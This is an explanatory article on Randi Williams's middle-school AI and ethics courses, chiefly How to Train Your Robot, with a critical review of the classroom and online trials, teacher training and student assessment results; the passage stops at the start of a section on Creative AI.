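# Randi Williams's AI and ethics curricula for middle school students

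## Who Randi Williams is and how the courses came about

Randi Williams is a computer scientist who studies how children understand artificial intelligence (AI) and designs courses that teach them about it. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Media Lab, she led the development of How to Train Your Robot, a one-week course for middle school students (aged about 11 to 14). Students train simple AI programs, use them in projects with a small robot, and consider whom their inventions might help or harm. Two other courses from the same research group are for students of the same age. Creative AI introduces computer-made art, and Dancing with AI introduces programs that respond to movement. All three courses teach AI literacy, which means knowing enough about how AI works and affects people to use it, question it and make things with it.

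Williams earned a bachelor's degree in computer engineering from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) in 2016, then joined Personal Robots, Cynthia Breazeal's group at the MIT Media Lab. According to her Media Lab profile page, *Randi Williams*, she completed a master's degree in 2018 and a doctorate in 2024. She first worked with much younger children through her PopBots project, which gave preschoolers a robot with a smartphone for a face and a LEGO body. In *How a Puzzle-Loving Kid Became an Expert in AI and Robotics*, an interview for the podcast AI for Kids, she recalled teaching more than 100 children and their teachers over two months. After PopBots, she could tell people who thought AI was too complicated that she had taught it to four-year-olds.

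She gave that interview while working at the Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that uses art and research to push for fairer AI. She had joined straight from MIT, and Roadtrip Nation's *Randi Williams* gives her title as AI researcher. By April 2025 she was research director at Day of AI, according to UMBC's *Keynote Speaker 2025* (2025). Day of AI, a non-profit that spun out of MIT's RAISE initiative (Responsible AI for Social Empowerment) in 2024, offers schools free AI lessons for ages 4 to 18. She was still its research lead when she wrote about her May 2026 TED talk. UMBC had announced in 2025 that she would become a research professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Human Computer Interaction Institute in July 2026, so she now holds that post if the move went as planned.

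Williams has explained what she thinks AI education is for in two public talks. In *Building the Next Generation of Responsible AI Creators*, her keynote at UMBC's student research day, Williams (2025) asked who in the audience had used a generative AI tool and then who understood how one works. She then showed slides that built a sentence one predicted word at a time. She said AI literacy prepares people to use technology "in meaningful ways, for expression and action", and argued that everyone can and should have it. She also wanted people from many disciplines to shape AI, and wanted leaders to be frank about its limits.

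Williams's TED talk challenged the common assumption that children who grow up with technology understand it. In *The Myth of the Digital Native*, she argues that they are working it out like everyone else, and that they are more prone than adults to treat a machine as a living thing. One child told her that Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, was a best friend. Others tried to trick the machines, asking a Google device whether it would mind being eaten. Williams wants to encourage this kind of testing because she fears that a child who trusts the friendly voice for every answer will come to rely on it too much. Her article is based on what she has watched children do over a decade, and it gives no figures for how common each behavior is. The short description in MIT Media Lab's *How to raise kids who question AI* gives a similar aim, that children should learn to see AI as a system they can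 question and shape rather than as magic.

Breazeal told Quartz in 2019 that children were now "AI natives". Williams accepts that they grow up surrounded by AI, but argues that this exposure alone teaches them little about it.

### Payne's curriculum and the course that grew from it

Williams did not write MIT Media Lab's *AI + Ethics Curriculum for Middle School*, though it is easy to credit her with it. The project behind it was the work of Blakeley Payne, another of Breazeal's graduate students. *AI + Ethics Curricula for Middle School Youth* (Williams, Ali and colleagues, 2022) has almost the same name but is about the three later courses.

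Payne published her lessons, *An Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Curriculum for Middle School Students*, in August 2019 and then wrote a master's thesis on them, *Can my algorithm be my opinion?* (2020). She had designed the course with researchers and teachers at the Harvard Graduate School of Education. Quartz reported that she tried it with 225 students at a school outside Pittsburgh in autumn 2018, then revised it for a summer camp of 28 children at the Media Lab.

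Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program derives its rules from examples. In one of Payne's exercises, students used Teachable Machine, Google's free web tool for training a classifier on images, sounds or body poses. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples, called training data, to sort new inputs into categories, in this case cats and dogs. Payne gave the students a lopsided set of pictures, so their classifier recognised cats better than dogs. They discussed why, altered the system and discussed it again.

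The error is harmless with cats and dogs, but the same kind of fault is called algorithmic bias when it affects people. A program with this bias makes systematic errors that disadvantage some groups, often because of its training data. In the interview with AI for Kids, Williams explained it using the experience of Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. A face recognition system could not detect Buolamwini's face until she put on a white mask, because its makers had trained it on too few faces with dark skin.

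Payne also taught students to look for stakeholders, meaning anyone who uses, makes or is affected by a system. Everyday AI credits Payne and her colleague Daniella DiPaola with an activity in which students redesign YouTube with its stakeholders in mind. At the start of the summer camp, students could name an average of 1.25 stakeholders in YouTube, and "I don't know" was among the most common answers. By the end of the week, the average was 3.19. The students had discussed YouTube during the camp, so the gain may be partly due to familiarity with that example.

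Some critics objected to teaching AI at this age. They argued in Quartz that lessons in kindness, citizenship or a foreign language would serve children better than lessons on systems that might be obsolete before they graduate, and timetables were already full. Payne replied that children of 10 to 14 are just beginning to reason about complex moral questions, and that most of them carry phones that use a lot of AI. She did change some of the content, however. When her Pittsburgh students considered whether a self-driving car should kill its driver or five pedestrians, they wanted to know why the car could not reverse, so she talked about YouTube instead.

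Those students had also been disappointed to learn that they would not be building robots. Williams's course includes a robot. The group describes the course on the MIT Media Lab's *How to Train Your Robot* page as an extension of the AI + Ethics curriculum, and Koperniak reports in *Bringing artificial intelligence and MIT to middle school classrooms* that it incorporates Payne's work. Earlier students had critiqued and redesigned AI systems such as YouTube. Williams and her colleagues added a good deal of building, with students making and testing their own systems in a version of Scratch, a free programming language in which children snap blocks together to make programs.

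The course reached Massachusetts classrooms in October 2019, during the state's STEM Week. In summer 2020 the group ran it online alongside Creative AI and Dancing with AI, and during the 2020–21 school year teachers around the country used its activities in their classrooms. The paper on all three courses came out in 2022. Williams's doctoral thesis, *Impact.AI* (2024), set the work in a wider framework for deciding what school students should know about AI. Its aim is for students to see themselves as "technosocial change agents", people who can use technology to bring about fairer social change.

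### Three design principles

Williams and colleagues built all three courses on the same principles. The first is active learning, in which students do something and then reflect on it. They might play one part of an algorithm in a game, or train a classifier and try to fool it, before the class discusses what happened. Williams and colleagues chose this approach partly because most middle school students lack the mathematics and programming that a university course on AI assumes, so they need to learn how an algorithm behaves from their own experiments. The team also cites research from 2005 and 2006 linking active learning with better recall and a better attitude to the subject, especially in the sciences. Because students left to explore may miss the point or draw the wrong conclusion, the courses also use worksheets and class discussion.

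The second principle, embedded ethics, means teaching each technical idea together with the ethical questions it raises, not in a separate lesson. University courses have tended to leave ethics to a separate course. Williams and her co-authors cite a 2018 study by Skirpan and colleagues, who found that students thought more broadly about the effects of what they were building when ethics was taught throughout a computer science course. They credit Payne, whose curriculum had already brought the approach to middle school. They also expected it to hold students' attention, since unfair or deceptive AI is a current problem in the apps that children use. One of their tools is the ethical matrix, a table of a system's stakeholders and the values each may care about. Students fill one in for an invention of their own, so they have to consider who else has an interest in it.

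The third principle is low barriers to access. The courses use art, dance and robots to reach students who would not sign up for a computing class. Students who cannot program can do unplugged activities, which teach a computing idea without programming, for instance through a game or role play. Creative AI covers generative adversarial networks (GANs), pairs of neural networks in which one makes media and the other classifies it as real or fake. A neural network is a program that learns by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Training a GAN on an ordinary computer could take days, so the group gave students ready-trained models that ran in a web browser.

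The software was free, but the robots cost $40 each, and students with slow internet connections struggled. Williams and her co-authors also warn that giving poorer schools only unplugged lessons to save money could widen the gap the courses were meant to narrow.

### The summer 2020 trial

The group had planned to teach in classrooms. When COVID-19 closed them, the group moved all three courses to video calls and ran each one twice. Each course ran from Monday to Friday, with a session of 2 to 2.5 hours a day. That made 10 to 12.5 hours in total, compared with 30 hours for the in-person version of How to Train Your Robot, so the online results come from a much shorter course.

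The LEGO Foundation, the US National Science Foundation and Amazon Future Engineer, Amazon's computer science education programme, helped to fund the work. The researchers found teachers through the Amazon programme's mailing list. They chose 11 of the 59 who expressed interest, paid them $500 each and trained them to teach alongside the research team. The teachers then recruited 78 students from 8 states, with an average age of about 12 and a half. Six students took two courses.

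Six of the 10 schools were Title 1 schools, which receive federal funds because many of their students come from low-income households. The other four included a homeschooling organisation for children with special needs and a magnet school serving rural Midwestern communities. The researchers asked teachers to pick students who were representative of their school but did not publish the students' race or family income, so the number of low-income children among the 78 is unknown.

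On the first day students filled in a questionnaire, though many questions got answers from fewer than half of them. Of the 74 who said whether they had heard of AI, 90.5% had. For each technology on a list except video calls, more than half said it used AI, and 77.3% of 44 said so of game consoles. The researchers took this as a sign that students needed help reasoning about what makes something AI. Only 17.1% of 35 thought they were smarter than AI, while 73.0% of 37 expected it to make jobs easier rather than take them over.

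The paper also reports that 81.1% of 37 students thought they and AI could share control of technology, but this figure probably comes from a question about making things. The questionnaire had one item about control and another about whether AI helps people make things, people help AI, or both. A third of students reportedly said that they alone could control AI, and the two shares add up to more than 100%, so they can hardly be alternative answers to the same question. If the 81.1% comes from the second item, it shows that students thought of AI as a partner in making things, but it is little evidence of their views on control.

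Other answers suggest that this was not an average group. Of 35 students, 71.4% considered themselves good with technology and 74.3% had a friend or relative who worked with it. The researchers were not surprised, because teachers had handpicked the students as good candidates, and they say that the sample may be unusually motivated. Every result from that summer calls for similar caution, because the groups were small and uneven, and the researchers wrote their own tests, which nobody had yet checked to see if they measured what they were meant to. No similar students took the tests without the course for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of any improvement came from the teaching. The researchers also taught the lessons with the teachers and graded the students' projects, and all five people who analysed the data had helped to design the courses.

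## How to Train Your Robot, its lessons and what students learned

How to Train Your Robot gives students three days of lessons and then two days to build a final project of their own. In the 2020 online version, Williams and colleagues set aside more than three hours for the project.

The first day starts with "Would You Rather?", a warm-up for thinking about the trade-offs designers face. The class then defines AI and plays AI or Not, a card game in which students argue about whether everyday technologies use it. After a video on ethics, students practise making decisions in a few ethical dilemmas. The day ends with small programming challenges that introduce the robot.

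### The tools

Students program in AI Blocks, the group's modified version of Scratch. It adds blocks for driving the robot, converting between speech and text, and using classifiers that students have trained. Students train image classifiers in Teachable Machine and import them into their programs to label images from the webcam. The group built its own text classifier into AI Blocks.

*Teacher Perspectives on How To Train Your Robot* (Williams, Kaputsos and Breazeal, 2021) describes the robot as a small car with motors, a distance sensor, line-following sensors, lights, buttons and a buzzer. In summer 2020 the group mailed robots to the students, who got to keep them.

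All of this runs in the Chrome browser, and the robot connects to it by Bluetooth. Students don't need to install anything or set up accounts, so a class can start quickly, even on low-powered laptops, and students can continue at home. Running in the browser also helps protect privacy, because Teachable Machine trains the classifier there and students' webcam pictures stay on their own computers.

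### Learning from pictures

On day two, students first design an algorithm, a set of step-by-step instructions, for an Alexa app that recommends pizzas. They write its rules in a spreadsheet as a decision tree, where each answer leads to another question or to a pizza. Then they move on to machine learning.

The instructors explain that a neural network combines the pixels of a picture into simple shapes, and those shapes into features such as a cat's whiskers. They train a classifier to recognise the hand signs for rock, paper and scissors, and students try making their own classifiers. The class then discusses algorithmic bias and watches videos about Joy Buolamwini's work on face recognition. Students see how poor training data can harm people before they use a classifier to control a robot.

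To check what students had understood, the researchers asked them to list up to five features a neural network might use to tell apart the four suits of playing cards. The 17 students who answered listed 4.65 features on average, of which the researchers accepted 2.82. Sixteen students named colour and 14 mentioned sharp points. Colour alone cannot separate hearts from diamonds, so a student also needs a feature related to shape.

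Some rejected answers, such as size, would not distinguish the suits, and others, like "one is shaped like a heart", were too vague. Some students also thought the network would count the sides of each shape, which the simple networks in the lesson could not do. The researchers admitted that nobody had told the students this, and suggested asking future students to draw the features instead.

Williams and her co-authors conclude that most students could identify the right features. That is fair for colour and points, but the researchers rejected about two in five of the suggestions. They asked the question only after the lesson, so they cannot tell how many students would have said "red and black" before it.

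### The ethical matrix

On day three, students redesign Alexa for use in schools. In groups, they draw up an ethical matrix, choosing which stakeholders and values to include, and use it to decide what features the new version should have. They also consider how the design would change if a different stakeholder group's concerns came first.

At the end of the day, each student answered a question about an imaginary Amazon toaster. Its owner says what kind of food is going in, and the toaster sets its own timer. The researchers asked whom Amazon should consult before selling it and what those people might care about. A small matrix for the toaster could look like this:

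| Stakeholder | Works well | Cost | Safety | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Toasts a bagel without burning it | A fair price | Switches off if food gets stuck | Amazon deletes the recordings |
| Amazon | Good reviews | A profit on each sale | No recalls | Recordings help to improve the product |
| Factory | Clear instructions for assembly | Cheap parts | Time to test each toaster | No strong interest |
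| Customer's young child | Understands a child's voice | No strong interest | A child cannot start it alone | Nobody listens in |

Filling in the boxes exposes conflicts. Amazon may want to keep recordings that its customers want deleted, and a toaster that understands a four-year-old's speech will also let the child turn it on.

Of the 10 students who completed the question, eight named customers and eight named the company, the stakeholders in the top two rows. All 10 mentioned money, and seven mentioned how people would receive the toaster's features. Only three thought of anyone else, such as the manufacturer, the shipping company or investors. The researchers had hoped that students might also consider regulators, but the form had room for only three stakeholders, which may have discouraged less obvious answers. Some students noticed a conflict of interests, pointing out that suppliers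 would care more about production costs than about how well the toaster worked.

### Sorting text with k-nearest neighbours

The rest of day three is about text. A computer needs numbers to compare words, so students learn about word vectors, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning. *Text Classification for AI Education* (Reddy, Williams and Breazeal, 2021) describes how the class worked out a vector for "princess" by deciding whether its scores for royalty, masculinity, femininity and age should be high or low. Students then used a word analogies website to plot jobs such as nurse, doctor and scientist, and saw gender bias in where some of them landed. This bias was in the vectors before the students added any data of their own.

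The course's text classifier uses k-nearest neighbours, a method that labels a new item by a vote among the k training examples most like it. Suppose a student wants the robot to tell requests to drive from requests to dance. To keep things simple, give each phrase two scores out of 10, one for travel and one for music, and plot the phrases on a graph. The new phrase, "get moving", scores 5 for travel and 4 for music. These are the student's six training examples, nearest first:

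| Training phrase | Label | Travel | Music | Distance from "get moving" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the door | Drive | 6 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Show me your moves | Dance | 5 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Spin around | Dance | 4 | 6 | 2.2 |
| Roll forward | Drive | 7 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Full speed ahead | Drive | 8 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Do a disco routine | Dance | 2 | 8 | 5.0 |

With k = 3, the three nearest phrases give one vote for driving and two for dancing, so the robot dances. With k = 5, it drives, by three votes to two. Students used a graph like this to see how the choice of k can change the answer.

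The real tool uses Google's Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each phrase into 512 numbers. It sets k to the square root of the number of training examples, so nine examples give k = 3. Students need at least five examples for each label, or k is too small. Their first project is a robot that responds to the commands Drive, Dance and Speak.

Reddy and her co-authors compared the tool with two others, giving each five examples per label, about as many as a child might enter. Their tool correctly classified 11 of 12 phrases as clickbait or not, and 11 of 12 film reviews as positive or negative. Machine Learning for Kids, a similar free tool, got 10 and 7 right, and a third tool, uClassify, got 5 right on each. The results are encouraging for a classifier with so little training data, but tests of 12 items are too small to rank the tools with much confidence.

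### The final projects

Students spent the last two days on a project of their own and presented it to family and friends at a showcase. They made a snake identifier, a robot that suggested TV shows and a "Mini Medical Robot" that gave first-aid advice when it recognised a picture of a cut finger. Of the 24 projects, 14 used machine learning, eight used the robot without machine learning and one was based on a decision-making activity from day two. That leaves one project unaccounted for.

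Two researchers scored the projects from 1 to 4, where 3 meant that a project met expectations. Not every student handed in every part, so the totals vary:

| What the researchers scored | Met or exceeded expectations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | 21 of 23 | 91% |
| Training data | 11 of 14 | 79% |
| Test data | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| Stakeholders | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Risks | 12 of 16 | 75% |
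| Feedback loop | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Program | 9 of 13 | 69% |
| Trained model | 3 of 5 | 60% |

Every student who submitted a list of stakeholders passed, though they only needed to name three suitable ones. Students had more trouble planning how to find out whether their inventions worked. Some had no source of test data, which are examples kept out of training to measure how well a classifier works on new input. Others planned to collect feedback that would not show whether the invention worked. One student who designed a robot maths tutor wanted to ask its pupils how much they liked it, but did not plan to check whether their maths improved.

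Williams and her co-authors write that almost all students met expectations in choosing a problem, programming and building a model, but the scores support this only for the choice of problem. Four of the 13 programs and two of the five models fell short, all receiving a 2, the score for approaching expectations. Three of those four programs had the same mistake in handling what the user typed. The fourth worked, but it was a remote control that used none of the ideas from the course.

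A bigger worry is that the researchers scored only five trained models, although 14 projects used machine learning. If students who got stuck were less likely to submit their work, the scores make the class look more successful than it was.

One of the weak models was meant to tell dog owners whether a food was safe. Its maker gave it 27 examples of safe foods and only 14 of unsafe ones, and it tended to call foods safe. The model used k-nearest neighbours, and two-thirds of its examples were safe foods, so a food that did not closely resemble any example would probably have mostly safe neighbours. Calling an unsafe food safe is also the more dangerous mistake for a dog. Adding 13 unsafe foods would have balanced the data.

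In another project, a student tried to tell a cold, flu and COVID-19 apart by their symptoms. All three can cause a cough or a sore throat, so examples with different labels sit close together on the graph, and a vote among the nearest ones is not much better than a guess. More examples would not have helped much. The student needed different information, such as a test result, or a different problem.

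The sources also give different numbers of students. In a short 2021 paper on the MIT Media Lab site, Williams counts five teachers and 29 students, of whom 25 agreed to let the researchers use their work. The researchers scored the projects of those 25. The slides for Williams, Kaputsos and Breazeal's talk, *Teacher Perspectives on How To Train Your Robot*, list seven teachers and 42 students. According to the paper that goes with the talk, the seven teachers recruited six students each, so 42 may be the number they recruited, or were supposed to recruit, rather than the number who attended. That would still not explain the two extra teachers.

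### Automatic feedback with LevelUp

A computer can detect some of these problems while a student is still working. For example, it can easily count training examples, and one project about diagnosing concussion lost marks for having fewer than five per label. *LevelUp* (Reddy, Williams and Breazeal, 2022) introduced a tool that automatically checks text-classification projects as students build them. According to Reddy's *Automatic Assessment of Block-Based Machine Learning Projects*, the tool shows students what they have done well and how they can improve.

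The team tested LevelUp by having each participant make two projects, one with the tool and one without. Project quality improved significantly after participants used LevelUp, and they generally found it useful and intuitive. But the researchers graded the projects against LevelUp's own rubric, so a student who followed the tool's advice would score better even without understanding text classification any better.

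Williams later added Sparki, a chatbot-like companion that runs on GPT, OpenAI's language model. In the abstract of a talk listed in Georgia Tech's *Upcoming Events* (2024), she says both tools give feedback in real time and encourage good programming and ethical thinking. Ethical thinking is much harder to check automatically than programming. Software can count the stakeholders a student lists, but it is less obvious how it would judge whether the student has understood what those stakeholders need.

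### RAICA and the problem of measuring ethics

Students in How to Train Your Robot found it difficult to empathise with people outside their own circle. One designed a project to feed homeless people but struggled to imagine their concerns. MIT researchers saw a similar problem in early tests of RAICA (Responsible AI for Computational Action), a later curriculum for middle and high school students. Students had trouble with the stages where they had to empathise with others and define a problem. RAICA now lets students play with an AI tool first and choose a problem they care about. They consider stakeholders, benefits and harms before they build anything, and return to these questions several times in each module.

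In *Supporting AI Literacy Teaching Through the Development of Assessments for Classroom Use*, Masla, Bosch and colleagues describe testing one of RAICA's five modules with nine teachers and 282 students in spring 2024. Students answered a few short questions, called an exit ticket, at the end of each lesson. The team judged 13 of the 20 questions useful for teaching and revised many of them. One question asked students to draw a neural network in an empty box. Only three of the nine teachers used it unchanged, and all those who changed it gave students a diagram to work from.

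The module's scoring guide for projects has stricter requirements about stakeholders than the one for How to Train Your Robot. To earn top marks, students must show extensive evidence that stakeholders contributed to the project, and their classifier must be accurate for most users.

In *Ethical Thinking*, Stump, Kang and colleagues (2025) then looked at what students had learned about ethics. Williams is not a co-author, but they thank her and others for helping to work ethics activities into RAICA. Of 97 students who completed an exit ticket, 59% correctly defined a stakeholder as anyone affected by a project. Another 28% thought only of people who use it or benefit from it. Half named a specific way to get feedback, such as a survey, while 38% gave vague answers like "contact them".

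The researchers also tested whether students would apply these ideas to a new situation. They described a school considering using AI to judge its annual drawing contest, and asked who might be affected and what benefits and harms might follow. Twenty-nine students from two private schools answered before and after a module on social robots. On average, they named more stakeholders (from 1.00 to 1.14) and benefits (from 1.93 to 1.96) after the module, and fewer harms (from 2.00 to 1.86). None of these changes was statistically significant.

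Stump and her co-authors still think that students may have gained a deeper understanding, citing a rise in bias from 16% to 21% of the harms students mentioned. But the overall mix of answers did not change significantly either, and the benefit students mentioned most often, both before and after the module, was that AI would be less biased than people. The results give little reason to think that the module improved students' ethical reasoning, but they do not rule it out, because the group was small and the contest came at the end of a questionnaire that took about 19 minutes, when students may have been tired.

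The contest question may also be harder for some students for reasons unrelated to ethics. Before the lessons, students at an education centre in a refugee camp in southeastern Africa named 0.85 harms on average, while students in the United States named 1.80. The researchers suggest that language, culture or the scenario could explain the gap, and they have been interviewing students at several sites to learn how they understand the questions.

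## Training teachers to run How to Train Your Robot

When Williams and Breazeal designed How to Train Your Robot, most AI lessons for children took place in after-school clubs or at schools already strong in science and technology. In a 2020 abstract on the MIT Media Lab site, they say they wanted to make such courses easier to scale up and working teachers easier to train. They therefore wrote the course for working middle school teachers and did not expect teachers or students to have programmed before.

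Williams and colleagues knew some of what might worry those teachers. In 2019, Vazhayil and colleagues had trained secondary school teachers in India to teach AI through projects and interviewed them afterward. The teachers were eager to start but unsure how to manage a class in which students explore for themselves. In 2019 and 2020, Williams and colleagues also heard from teachers after they had taught How to Train Your Robot.

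### Materials and training

Teachers received an educator guide, slides, student worksheets and programming guides. AI researchers and a middle school teacher wrote the educator guide, which explains how to run the discussions and the programming and suggests variations for students with different strengths. For the lesson on algorithmic bias, the teacher plays a video from the slides and leads the class through discussion questions. About half of the activities in the classroom version don't use computers.

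The programming guides assume very little prior knowledge. One on the MIT Media Lab course site, made for Massachusetts STEM Week 2020, starts with students driving the robot across the floor. It warns that the setting for a 90-degree turn depends on the surface under the robot. A newcomer could easily mistake an inaccurate turn for a bug in the program.

AI researchers trained the teachers by leading them through the activities as if they were students. The teachers also made short versions of the programming projects, so they ran into some of the likely problems before their classes did. The researchers spent extra time on the robots and on two things they considered hard to teach: a clear definition of AI and a balanced view of its benefits and harms. Williams's slides list about eight hours of training for a week-long course.

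The materials are free, and teachers may adapt them for non-commercial use. Schools that also want training can contact i2 Learning, the non-profit that helped create the course.

### The 2019 classroom trial

The group tried out an AI curriculum in Somerville, Massachusetts, in spring 2019 and then How to Train Your Robot at an i2 Learning summer camp in Boston. That October, seven teachers taught the course to about 90 students during the state's STEM Week. The course replaced the students' normal lessons for five full school days, or about 25 hours. Many of the teachers were not very familiar with STEM subjects, according to Koperniak.

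The teachers took a condensed version of the course over two days of training. They then ran the lessons and could change them as they saw fit, and the designers were available to help with technical problems.

Three of the seven teachers took part in the research. One taught maths at an urban Title 1 school and was comfortable with technology but had never taught computer science. The other two worked at a rural school with fewer than 100 students. One had trained at a technical school and could program, while the other was starting their first year of teaching maths and science and was less comfortable with technology. Students at both schools had already programmed in Scratch.

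The curriculum's robots were not ready in time for the training, so the teachers practised on a larger robot that connected to the computer by USB. They then had to connect the curriculum's robots over Bluetooth in front of their students, and most of their requests for help came on the first day of class. More came on the fourth day, after a server that one of the programming activities relied on went offline.

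The maths teacher said, "The robot was the biggest issue." The rural teacher who could program thought that students got more involved in the robot and programming than in the AI, and that some let others do the work. But the same teacher found the class more engaged than usual, and the new teacher saw students get better at helping each other when things broke.

Teachers had mixed opinions of the discussions. They liked the AI or Not card game, but the maths teacher said the ethical dilemmas confused students. The same teacher called algorithmic bias an "uncomfortable conversation", though one the students understood.

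Williams and her co-authors then revised the course. They tied the activities more closely to school standards for reading, writing and computer science, and gave teachers more ways to adapt them. They also replaced most of the technology:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | Hand-built, with an Arduino circuit board | A commercial robot that runs on a micro:bit, a small computer made for schools |
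| Programming | ScratchX, an older version of Scratch, to which students had to add the robot controls by hand | AI Blocks, based on Scratch 3.0, which loads the controls more easily |
| Training classifiers | Machine Learning for Kids, which required teachers to register with IBM and limited the number of models | Teachable Machine and the group's own text classifier, with no accounts and no limit |

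The limit on models mattered because students learn by training a classifier, seeing where it fails and training another. The new tools also made classes rely less on outside services. The published list of revisions is less specific about the discussions, and includes nothing to make talking about bias less awkward.

### The 2020 online trial

The second group of teachers was more experienced with technology. All seven taught computer science or another STEM class, and they had been teaching for between 2 and 24 years, with an average of 12. Six worked in Title 1 public schools and the seventh directed a homeschooling network. Two had already taught something about AI, while most of the others were new to it.

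The lower count of five teachers in Williams's short 2021 paper may cover only one of the course's two runs that summer, since the group's 2022 paper reports two to five teachers per workshop. None of the papers explains the difference.

The teachers had much more help than those in 2019. Two researchers introduced each new idea in about 10 minutes, managed the transitions between activities and stayed to help. Pairs of teachers led the activities with small groups of students. After each session, the researchers spent an hour preparing the teachers for the next day.

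Every day the researchers asked which activities had engaged students most and what students had struggled with. Programming was the most common answer to both questions. Teachers liked that students could train a classifier, test it and then use it in their own program. One said that this "puts all of the pieces into one". But students who were new to Scratch had to learn it at the same time as the AI, and several teachers wanted a Scratch course first.

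The teachers also wanted more time. "There was more here but a week is not enough time," one said. Another suggested sending students a list of key terms a week ahead. Some teachers made up the time by helping students after class. One reviewed the material during a break and found that students grew more confident once they had learned it in a way that suited them.

Video calls made it harder for teachers to see which students were stuck. Students would say they were fine, and the teacher would later find they had not saved their program. One teacher compared getting students to talk to "pulling teeth". Some of these problems probably came from the video calls and not from the course, since a teacher in a classroom can look over a student's shoulder.

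Teachers mentioned the ethics activities less often in their daily answers but spoke highly of them at the end of the week. One teacher valued the ethical matrix because students could see on paper who was involved in a product and ask why it was the way it was. Teachers also thought that the mostly female staff and the two researchers, both women of colour, helped students feel they belonged.

The robots were popular, and one teacher said that an autistic student had "latched on" to them, but teachers worried about paying for them. They said they would have more students share each robot or teach without them. AI Blocks has an on-screen robot for classes without a real one, though Williams and her co-authors cite research suggesting that on-screen objects are imperfect substitutes for physical ones.

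Six teachers reported using some of the activities with their own students that autumn. This is a better sign than praise at the end of a workshop, because they had to fit the activities into an ordinary timetable. It does not show that they could teach the whole course, and the paper does not record which activities they chose or how the lessons went.

### Did the teachers feel prepared?

Williams and colleagues conclude that suitable training made even teachers new to computer science feel ready to teach the course, and that these teachers kept their students interested. The evidence is stronger for the students' interest than for the teachers' confidence. Teachers in both trials described excited students, and in 2020 some students asked for extra work.

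There is little evidence on whether teachers felt prepared. In interviews in 2019, the researchers asked how effective the training had been and what more would have helped, but none of the answers they published is about the training. They mention "some nervousness from those who were newer to the topic", but don't make clear whether they mean teachers or students. They say they reviewed the interviews to improve the course and did not analyse them systematically.

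None of the questions listed for 2020 was about whether teachers felt prepared. The closest published answer came from a teacher who had taught an overview of AI to high school students but had never discussed AI with middle school students, and who said, "With this I think I could." Another teacher said the course had helped them understand AI well enough to break it down for a class.

The 2020 teachers are also the wrong group for testing a claim about newcomers to computer science. A STEM teacher might never have programmed, but the paper does not describe any of the seven that way. The claim therefore rests mainly on two of the three teachers interviewed in 2019, the maths teacher and the first-year teacher, since the third could already program.

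Those two teachers taught their own classes for a full week with unreliable robots, which is real evidence that a newcomer can run the course. The 2020 trial adds little to that evidence because its teachers didn't have to do the hardest parts alone. They led activities after a researcher had explained the idea, with a partner and two experts on the call.

### Teachers in their own classrooms

The group then started a longer trial without co-teachers. It invited teachers from around the country to use the activities throughout the 2020–21 school year, according to the MIT Media Lab course site. In the notes to her February 2021 slides, Williams wrote that the study was "currently running".

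The group does not seem to have published the trial's results. Neither the course site nor Williams's CV from about 2023 lists a paper on it. The abstract of her 2024 thesis mentions an evaluation of what students learned from her courses and tools, but not a year-long classroom trial. On her page about the thesis project, Williams says about 50 teachers and hundreds of students had used How to Train Your Robot over four years. These figures show the course's reach, but not how many of those teachers ran it alone or how they got on.

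A later MIT study gives some idea of what teachers running How to Train Your Robot may have faced. In *Understanding Teacher Perspectives and Experiences After Deployment of AI Literacy Curriculum*, Ravi, Broski and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven teachers from art, business and computer science who had taught a module of RAICA, a later MIT curriculum, in their own classrooms. Depending on the module, their students built an interactive art installation, a chatbot or an app about their school. The teachers received training and met weekly with the researchers while they taught.

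Like the teachers in Williams's trials, these teachers reported that students were interested, and felt that they themselves had learned a lot about AI. Some drew on the other subjects they taught. One called the module "an art class disguised as a CS class".

But several dropped the AI parts of projects because they ran out of time or had technical problems. Some of those problems were with Scratch and Teachable Machine, which Williams and her co-authors had adopted to make teaching easier. Some teachers said they felt underprepared. One found the teacher's guide too vague, another did not feel confident responding to students' fears about AI, and a third wanted an extra month to learn the material. They asked for video tutorials and for someone to go through their code with them one to one.

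Ravi and colleagues studied a different curriculum, RAICA, and do not report how many of the seven felt underprepared, so their study cannot show how teachers would manage with How to Train Your Robot. It does suggest that good tools and a guide may not be enough once the researchers leave. A teacher short on time can finish an art project without its classifier, and the students then miss the lesson's purpose.

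Teachers with computer science experience still need training. Noh, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *You Can Actually Do Something*, cite a 2025 report that fewer than half of US computer science teachers feel equipped to teach AI. They worked for a year with five high school teachers who had taught computer science for 4 to 12 years. Together they wrote four lessons on AI auditing, which means testing a system from the outside by giving it planned inputs and looking for patterns in the results.

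The teachers attended a week-long workshop in summer 2024, finished the lessons in online meetings that autumn, taught them in their own classes and then attended a second week-long workshop. When interviewed before the project, they knew about algorithmic bias mostly from books and the news. One teacher, Chloe, spoke of people accused of crimes "based on… data" and waved her hands, apparently unsure what the data were. A year later she talked about systems she had dealt with herself, such as concert ticket sales and her school's software for tracking students. The teachers had also become more aware of the harm such systems can do and what people can do about it.

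These five teachers received far more support than the 2019 teachers did. They had two full weeks and months of meetings for four lessons, while the 2019 teachers had two days for a 25-hour course. Teachers may need this much support to lead a conversation about bias with confidence. But the researchers had known the five teachers for 6 to 11 years and paid them for their time, which few school districts could match. The researchers studied how the teachers' own thinking changed, not how well their students learned.

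## Creative AI, Dancing with AI and a later course on AI and wellbeing

Williams's colleagues did most of the earlier work on the other two courses from summer 2020. Safinah Ali and Daniella DiPaola led the work on Creative AI, and Brian Jordan led that on the programming tools for Dancing with AI. Williams led a later course, AI for Wellbeing, in which students program a talking robot.

### Creative AI

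Creative AI is about programs that make pictures, music and text. According to MIT Media Lab's *Creative AI* page, nobody was teaching school-age children about GANs when the group designed Creative AI, but children were already using them. In *What are GANs?*, Ali, DiPaola and Breazeal (2021) describe a middle school student who saw a TikTok advert for a face-swapping app and used the app to put her face on Hermione Granger.

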